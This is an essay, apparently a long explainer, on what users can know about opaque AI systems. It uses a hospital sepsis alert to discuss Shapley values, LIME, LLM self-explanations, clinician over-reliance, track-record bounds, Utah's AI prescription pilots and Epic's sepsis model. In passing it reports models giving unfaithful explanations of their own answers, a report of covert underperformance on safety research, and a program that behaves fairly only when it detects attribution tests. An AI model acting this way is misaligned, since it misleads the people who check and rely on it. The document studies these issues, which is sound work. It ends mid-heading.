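Suppose a model gives every patient a probability of either 1% or 99%. Each prediction then has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. A nurse who knows only that the model's alert goes off for half of her patients still has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will go off for the next one.

K has to be what the user has actually worked out. An engineer who has all the weights and measurements could in principle calculate f(x), so if K included everything that follows from them, her uncertainty would be 0 before she did the calculation. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow for this when they describe epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that people could obtain in principle but perhaps not in practice.

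To compare ways of reducing this uncertainty, we can borrow a measure from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They call uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment would reduce it, and measure the experiment's value by its expected information gain. For a user's uncertainty about an output, this is:

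information gain = H(f(x) | K) − average of H(f(x) | K and the test's result)

They use the idea to choose which clarifying question a chatbot should ask. They also criticise a method that classed the uncertainty from an unclear question as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, but then proposed to reduce it by asking the user to clarify.

A hospital can use old records to reduce uncertainty about whether an alert will go off for the next patient before anyone has measured that patient. Suppose the alert would have gone off for 100 of 1,000 past patients. A nurse who knows only this rate has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next patient's alert. If the records also show that the alert would have gone off for all 50 dialysis patients and for 50 of the other 950, her average uncertainty falls to 0.28 bits once she knows whether the next patient is on dialysis.

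Sometimes a better measurement of the patient is enough to remove the uncertainty. In the ten-layer toy network, suppose the nurse knows only that the patient's temperature, on the network's scale, is between 0.295 and 0.305. The alert goes off for about 39% of that range, so even if she can do all the network's arithmetic, she has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether it will go off. If a more precise thermometer narrows the range to between 0.29995 and 0.30005, the alert goes off everywhere in it, so no uncertainty remains.

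A proof can reduce uncertainty about a model's outputs for many patients at once. Suppose a thermometer has 100 possible readings and all other measurements stay fixed. If every pattern of alerts across those readings is equally likely, a user has 100 bits of uncertainty about the pattern. A proof that a higher temperature never lowers the score leaves only 101 patterns, because the alert can start at any of the 100 readings or never go off. This reduces the uncertainty to about 6.7 bits, so seven well-chosen test runs are enough to find the pattern.

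However, the number of bits doesn't measure how much a test matters. If the system misses one patient in 1,000 and nobody knows which, the uncertainty about whether it will miss the next patient is only about 0.01 bits. A hospital that chose its tests by information gain alone would learn about dialysis patients first, even if the patients the system misses are the ones who die. If the hospital instead used expected loss, the measure that Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer, and assigned a large enough loss to a missed case, it would learn about the missed patients first.

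## What explanations of a single output tell a user

Testing the sepsis system on past patients can show how often it misses someone, but the dead man's family needs an explanation of a single output to learn why he scored 0.2. Software can calculate how much each measurement contributed to a score, a language model can generate a written explanation of its output, and researchers can trace the steps inside a network. An explanation is useful to a nurse if it helps her predict how the system would score a slightly different patient, or notice that an output is wrong.

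### Dividing a score between two inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose a toy sepsis model has two yes-or-no inputs and gives these scores:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
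| No recent surgery | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Recent surgery | 0.20 | 0.20 |

One patient has had surgery and has no fever, so he scores 0.20. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average score is 0.275. SHAP divides the difference, −0.075, between the two inputs. It starts from the average, takes account of the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how the average changes:

| Order | Change from surgery | Change from no fever |
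|---|---|---|
| Surgery first | 0.275 to 0.20 (−0.075) | 0.20 to 0.20 (0) |
| Fever first | 0.125 to 0.20 (+0.075) | 0.275 to 0.125 (−0.15) |

An input's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

surgery = (−0.075 + 0.075) ÷ 2 = 0

no fever = (0 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = −0.075

A nurse who saw these values would probably think that the surgery made no difference and that the patient scored low because he had no fever. She might count on an alert if he developed a fever, but none would come, because this model ignores fever in patients who have had surgery.

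*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a similar example, in which a college predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their other characteristics. Yet for one such student, honours status gets a Shapley value of 0, while her subject and home background get nonzero values. If the model's predictions change only for arts students outside the honours programme, honours status becomes her most important input, although the predictions for honours students are the same as before.

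Shapley values correctly explain how a patient's score came to differ from the average, but the explanation depends on whom the average includes. If the hospital compared the patient only with other surgical patients, both values would be 0, because all surgical patients score 0.20. The nurse, however, wants to know what would happen if this patient developed a fever, and Shapley values don't show that.

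The two questions have the same answer when a model is additive, meaning that each input adds its own amount to the score regardless of the other inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the answers differ. A doctor looks at a plot of Shapley values for a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to hers, the values for age rise as age rises. But if she entered a higher age for her patient and changed nothing else, his predicted risk would fall, because age also affects how the model treats other inputs. The paper proposes giving doctors a card that shows how far such a plot could be off for similar patients. Sometimes a doctor would learn from the card only that she shouldn't draw any conclusion from the plot.

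In practice, software usually estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly, because thirty inputs can form over a billion combinations. *Explainability is Not a Game* cites experiments on larger models in which the estimates had almost no correlation with the exact values. Developers can also manipulate the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the risk of "fairwashing", or using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. Attribution software often feeds a model artificial people with mixed-up characteristics. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how fairwashing could work by building a program that recognised these artificial people and treated them fairly while discriminating against real ones.

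### What attributions leave open

Even with exact Shapley values from an honest developer, the nurse may not know how a fever would change the patient's score. A second toy model gives a score of 0.35 to patients with neither sign, 0.05 for fever alone, 0.20 for surgery alone and 0.50 for both. Its average is also 0.275, and the patient with surgery and no fever gets the same score and the same two Shapley values as before, but a fever would raise his score to 0.50. In a third model, with scores of 0, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.15 in the same order, the nurse sees the same information, but a fever would lower his score to 0.15.

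*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the average, and linear, meaning that if we add two models together, their contributions add up too. SHAP has both properties. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This is because the contributions depend on outputs for many different patients, while the nurse's question is about patients very like this one. A flexible model's behaviour can change near one patient while changes elsewhere offset the effect, leaving the contributions the same.

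The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail for every model. It also does not rule out a simpler method, in which the nurse changes "no fever" to "fever", runs the model again and compares the outputs.

The man's family would also want to know whether his score was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods can't show this. One method, LIME, creates artificial cases close to the real one, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. Suppose LIME shows that a woman would have been more likely to get a loan if she had asked for more money. If she is right that this makes no sense, and the weighted sum fits well, the model must be wrong about somebody similar to her. But it may still be right about her, so the bank has no good reason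 to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other methods, one that finds the most similar case with a different output and one that finds a few inputs that are enough to keep the output the same. They don't prove a limit for Shapley values, but they doubt that these values can reliably reveal even an error about a similar case, because the values depend on distant cases.

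They recommend looking for other evidence: a wrong input, a relevant fact the model never received, or disagreement among equally good models. If 45 of 100 retrained sepsis models would have sent an alert for the man and 55 wouldn't, at least 45 are wrong about what his measurements warranted, whichever answer is right. This doesn't prove the hospital's model was one of them, but it gives the family a better argument than a list of contributions would.

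### Reasons in the model's own words

A language model can explain its answer to a nurse in ordinary English and respond to follow-up questions. But it writes the explanation one token at a time, just as it writes the answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the answer. The degree to which an explanation does this is called its faithfulness. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern when they explained their choices.

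Nobody knows what caused most of a model's answers, so researchers can't compare the stated reasons with the true causes. Many instead measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's other outputs.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanation of one answer helped 28 volunteers predict its answer to a related question. The volunteers first saw only a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and in a second phase they also saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 questions, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Persuasive but irrelevant details in some explanations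 led people to abandon a correct guess. Schuff and colleagues similarly found that explanations could change how predictable a system felt without improving people's predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report larger benefits. They tested 18 newer models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease and differ in one or two respects. Five other language models did the predicting. Improvement is harder when predictions are already good, so they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

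normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 70% to 79% is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%. But about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

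On the same scale, Hong and Roth's volunteers gained only about 5%. The studies used different models and questions, but who made the predictions may explain more of the gap. Hong and Roth also gave explanations to two AI judges, whose accuracy rose by an average of about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. They measured much less benefit for people than for the AI judges, which are often used in place of people.

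*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges can bypass the explanations they are supposed to test. The judges had to predict how a program would label texts, such as which occupation it would assign to the subject of a short biography. The study used texts chosen so that the program mislabelled half of them, so a judge who labelled every text correctly would match the program only 50% of the time. On several datasets, judges who were told only the task and the possible labels matched it over 70% of the time. They could apparently guess many of the program's mistakes without learning anything about it, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. When the study replaced the labels with names like "Class 1", the highest scores went to an explanation that merely revealed the hidden labels.

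This doesn't overturn Mayne and colleagues' result, because they subtract the accuracy that predictors reach without explanations. But an explanation might help a predictor think about heart disease without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. When Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models, and by 1.7 to 4.3 points across all five families. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. If so, that information accounts for only a small part of the gain.

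Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may be more useful than reasons it adds afterwards. In Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning written beforehand improved an AI judge's exact predictions of their answers by 18 to 24 points, while reasons added afterwards improved them by 3 to 4 points. Much of the benefit remained when the judge used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Rewriting attributions in more fluent English didn't make them more useful.

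### Tracing the steps

To find out what produced an output, researchers can change something inside the network and see whether the output changes. The first toy model of surgery and fever could be a small network with one hidden ReLU unit. The unit receives fever minus surgery, with each counted as 1 or 0, so it outputs 1 only if a patient has a fever and no recent surgery. The score is:

score = 0.05 + 0.15 × surgery + 0.60 × hidden unit

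For a patient with a fever after surgery, the unit receives 1 − 1 = 0, and the score is 0.20. An engineer who suspects that surgery cancels out the fever can cut the connection from surgery to this unit and run the network again. The unit then outputs 1, and the score rises to 0.80. She has found that the model ignores fever after surgery, a rule that the Shapley values did not show and that a doctor could object to.

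For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model produced internal signals for Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with signals for California, the model answered Sacramento.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation sounded sensible, so without the trace nobody would have had a reason to doubt the explanation.

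Such traces are still partial. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work. They traced a more readable stand-in for the network, which they corrected to give the same output on each prompt, but it may have reached that output by different steps than the network did. If most neurons are readable, as Cammarata argues, researchers may not need a stand-in.

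Changing the inside of a network can also put it in a state that no real input would produce. In the three-layer toy network that takes only temperature, a patient at 0.45 scores 0.4 and gets no alert. If an engineer switches off the second unit in the middle layer to test whether it is responsible, the score becomes −1.6, although no temperature from 0 to 1 gives a score below 0. The test shows that the unit affects the score, but not what the network would do for any real patient. Full access to a model doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI measured a drop in its own model's performance without finding the exact cause.

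### Whether clinicians catch more mistakes

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

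The researchers also built biased models, including one that was too ready to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas could have warned the clinicians that something was wrong, but they mostly followed the bad advice anyway.

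Other experiments have had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, an overall score can improve even if clinicians catch no more errors. The review also lists this experiment among three that sometimes found over-reliance or similar biases. The risk of these biases was greatest when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. According to *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, explanations had less consistent effects than whether the AI was right and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand.

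Much of this research measures trust. Explanations can increase trust, decrease it or leave it unchanged, as *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* notes, and more trust is an improvement only if the tool is trustworthy. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that richer explanations, even incorrect ones, can increase over-reliance. It also cites evidence that people are less likely to accept AI advice uncritically if they have to form their own judgment first. Experience alone may not correct over-reliance, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* finds that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

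Explanations attached to alerts can help the nurse in the sepsis case spot a false alarm, but they can't help her find a patient the system misses, because that patient triggers no alert. She would have to look up the explanations for patients the system scores as low risk, and she has twelve patients whose scores change every fifteen minutes.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build models people can understand directly. If a separate explanation matched a black box in every case, she says, it could replace the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that a person who challenges such an explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model.

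This is a good objection to LIME, which fits a simpler model to the original. It applies less well to the Shapley values in the toy example, which were calculated exactly from the model's own scores. They misled the nurse because she needed the answer to a different question. The example still supports Rudin's conclusion, because a nurse who had the table of four scores could answer either question herself.

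Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, saying it is often untrue for tables of meaningful measurements, such as patient or criminal records. If very many models fit the data about equally well, some are likely to be simple. One simple model that she and her colleagues found predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida. Miller and Blume's logistic regression, also fairly easy to read, matched their neural networks.

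In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia by adding up a separate curve for each measurement and a few for pairs of measurements, so doctors can look at every curve. It scored about 0.86 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly better than a random forest. The doctors could see that the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients, but the developers could find the curve and remove it.

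Readable models are harder to build for images, because a doctor can't interpret a single pixel. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of typical examples. It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. A user can see which two wings the network rated as similar, but she may not know why, because a neural network still calculates the similarity. No readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model in open-ended conversation.

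People may also miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prices, and others did not. When the model had few inputs, those who saw the calculation could better predict its estimates. But participants who saw the calculation were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

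## Relying on a tool for its record

The nurse in the sepsis case relied on the alert because she had seen it catch patients the staff would have missed, although she never saw an explanation of a score. People trust thermometers and painkillers for much the same reason, and several philosophers think a good enough record can also justify trusting a machine-learning system that nobody understands.

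### Trust without an explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that medicine, too, often can't meet the demand that experts justify their recommendations by showing how they follow from known causes and the principles of the field. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilizes mood. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of a system's accuracy at a specific task can matter more than an explanation.

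A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s they gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients taking a placebo.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. Suppose an opaque program calculates doses of chemotherapy. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, that is, if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the program's results with known answers and experimental data, checking whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change, the history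 of similar programs, and expert judgment.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program too, and it may be just as opaque. Like Rudin's objection, this one counts against LIME but not against a model simple enough to read. In the pneumonia model, for example, doctors could see the misleading asthma curve. Testing that model on the hospitals' past records wouldn't have exposed this dangerous fault, because patients with asthma really had died less often.

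In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra doubts that readable models will stay competitive. He argues that building one depends on how well people understand the illness, and that this understanding is unlikely to grow as fast as data and computing power. If he is right, hospitals will more often have to choose between a model they can read and one with a better record.

### Believing an output and acting on it

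Durán and Jongsma accept that even a justified belief doesn't tell a doctor what to do. They imagine a program that predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Some doctors would immediately give antibiotics to a baby at increased risk. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and think they are putting safety first.

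In their published reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) agree that a clinician might be justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis of cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But they add that in medicine, whether to believe a diagnosis and whether to act on it are not always easy to separate. With the sepsis alert, for example, the nurse gets either an alert or nothing, depending on a threshold of 0.6. Whoever chose that threshold had already decided how many false alarms were worth one more caught case, so the nurse receives a recommendation along with the prediction.

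The record of a program tested alone also doesn't show how patients will fare once people use it. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that patients benefit only if clinicians interpret the outputs well, so a hospital that always prefers the more accurate black box might harm them. They were replying to some defenders of black boxes, who had warned that insisting on explanations even when this reduces accuracy could be a "lethal prejudice".

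How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and Sullivan applies it to machine learning in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She compares a network that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles with one whose makers said it could identify sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The networks use roughly the same method and are similarly opaque. But doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance can indicate cancer, whereas the supposed link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and wrongly accepting it could encourage discrimination.

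Sullivan argues that higher stakes call for more independent evidence that a model's patterns hold in the world, and for more transparency about which patterns the model uses. Researchers couldn't have learned from an accuracy figure alone that the network depended heavily on makeup and hairstyle, although the theory under test was about the shape of the face. They found this by examining which parts of the photographs mattered.

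She writes about when a model helps people understand something, and she leaves open whether some high-stakes uses need less transparency. But the point about evidence applies to high-stakes decisions too. A hospital should want a longer track record for a sepsis alert than for a program that recommends acne cream.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a failure. If it fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. With 100 cases and a failure rate of 3%, this is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to get through 100 cases, so statisticians call 3% the 95% upper bound. For other numbers of cases, a good approximation is:

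upper bound = 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a hospital that wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a failure.

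In the autumn of 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company's conditions for moving to the next stage include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

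If a system seriously harms none of its first 100 patients, its rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if it seriously harms none of its first 500. A system that seriously harms one patient in 200 on average has a 61% chance of seriously harming none of its first 100.

In the first stage, doctors can also stop a bad prescription before it harms anyone, so a lack of injuries is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The agreement rate is better evidence about the AI, though doctors can agree with a mistake. If they reject 5 prescriptions out of 100, the AI meets the 95% target, but the upper bound on its long-run rejection rate is about 10%.

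ABC News reports that in the last stage doctors will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. To bound the failure rate at 0.1% from the 10% sample alone, they would need 3,000 reviews without a failure, or about 30,000 prescriptions.

These guarantees are weak, but it is sensible to accept them for acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe cases, so most of its mistakes should do limited harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes clear that the state is relaxing certain rules for the company, not endorsing its technology.

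The bound also depends on people noticing failures. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctors must check its first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then about 10% of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary. If the first 250 checks find no failures, the bound is 1.2% for each class. But the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A doctor who checks a renewal soon after the AI issues it might count such a case as a success.

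A record can look good overall and still provide almost no evidence about a small group. If five of the first 100 acne patients have an uncommon skin condition and all five do well, the rate of bad outcomes among patients like them could still be as high as 45% (the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound).

The nurse's experience was weaker evidence than any of these records, because she could remember the patients the alert had caught but might never have heard about those it missed.

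### A guarantee for the average patient

Conformal prediction uses a tool's record to attach a margin of error to each new output. It works with any model, however opaque.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible cause of a patient's breathing failure. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and looks up the probability the model gave each patient's true diagnosis. The tenth lowest of these 99 probabilities is 0.15. For each new patient, the program then lists every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.70 to pneumonia, 0.20 to heart failure and 0.10 to chronic lung disease, the doctor sees only pneumonia and heart failure on the list.

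On average, such lists contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, the probability the model gives her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the patients are ranked by that probability. The list leaves out her true diagnosis only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which has a 10% chance. This holds however the model works, but a poor model's lists are longer and less useful.

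However, the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 new patients, of whom 100 have just had surgery. The lists contain the true diagnosis for 855 of the other 900 patients (95%), but for only 45 of the surgical patients (45%). The total is 900 of 1,000, or 90%, as promised. A doctor who tells a surgical patient that the list is 90% certain to include his illness is giving him twice the true probability.

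The hospital could repeat the procedure with 99 past surgical patients and get a 90% guarantee for that group. But it will soon have too few patients to do the same for narrower groups, such as women over 80 who have had bowel surgery and take a particular drug. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that when measurements vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% for every possible patient without making assumptions about the data makes predictions too vague to be useful.

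### Easy tasks and repeated tries

A hospital that uses one language model for many jobs might want to predict whether it will succeed at a new one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), since published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict this from a model's record on other tasks. They rated questions on 18 scales for how much each question requires abilities such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. From the results of 15 language models on 63 tasks, they calculated each model's level on each scale, the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Another program then used a question's ratings to predict whether a model would answer it correctly.

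The predictions were right about 88% of the time on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, according to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the project. Zhou and colleagues' method was also more accurate than programs that learned directly from the text of the questions. Its advantage was larger on new tasks and new benchmarks than on familiar kinds of questions, which is encouraging because a simple average is least informative about unfamiliar tasks. However, the 88% figure should be judged against how often the model succeeds, because if it answers 88% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be equally accurate.

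Ratings of difficulty may help less when models fail at things people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions of this kind, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each variant.

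| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that some model had got wrong, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The gap between the two measures still shows that relying on a single-try score is risky when a model must do a job correctly every time.

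If Claude Opus 5.5's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right only about 23% of the time (0.912^16). It did better because its errors clustered on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Sixteen tries at four questions are therefore not 16 independent cases, and treating them as independent in the 3/n formula would make the bound too low.

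Success on one question also didn't reliably predict success on closely related ones. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three variants only 11 times in total. People's success didn't predict the models' success either, since questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed. If a hospital is worried about strange errors, even a long list of cases its tool has solved may leave out the variant that the tool fails.

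### When the patients or the system change

A tool's record is good evidence about new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it is later used on. Sullivan notes that the melanoma network is accurate only on white skin, because of bias in its training images. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

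The best-known case involves a real sepsis alert from Epic, a company that sells health-records software. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the model, which rated patients every 15 minutes, like the invented system. Epic had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63.

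At the chosen threshold, the model would have sent alerts for 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it did catch, all but 183 had received antibiotics promptly anyway.

The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can often understand, but Epic kept its details secret. Hospitals therefore had to rely on the seller's record unless they ran their own tests, and a hospital that used the model without either might well be negligent. Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model to their own setting before using it, and that Wong and colleagues had not done so.

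In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well, but a doctor who places one already suspects an infection, so the alert adds little. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, counted only the scores that the original model gave before clinicians had recognised the illness, and found that it did about as well as guessing.

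Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients at 24 hospitals who triggered an alert from the Epic model rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But nurses could no longer use the old record to judge how often an alert meant sepsis, and Michigan turned its alerts off.

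Training a model on a hospital's own patients reduces this kind of mismatch but produces a new model with no record. Five hundred cases without a failure for the old version put no bound on the new version's failure rate unless the hospital has evidence that the two behave alike. The hospital can run both on past patients and have doctors examine the cases where they disagree, but those cases may not include a rare failure.

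Users of a hosted model may not control when it changes. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to develop their questions, but before they ran the final test, Google withdrew it and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Even when the model stays the same, a different setting can make an old record misleading. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

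## Who is to blame when no one foresaw the output

Suppose the hospital had tested the sepsis system on its own patients and bought it from a careful company, and the man recovering from bowel surgery died anyway. His family may want to know whether anyone is to blame. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if she had enough control over what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might follow from her act (the knowledge condition).

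Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) say in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that ignorance or a lack of control excuses a person only if it isn't her own fault. A drunk driver who can't steer properly is still to blame because he chose to drink.

A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She isn't to blame for the deaths, although she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Her job also gives her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, and she can neglect these even on days when nothing breaks. A person may also owe others an account of what she did and why, even if she did nothing wrong.

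### The argument for a gap

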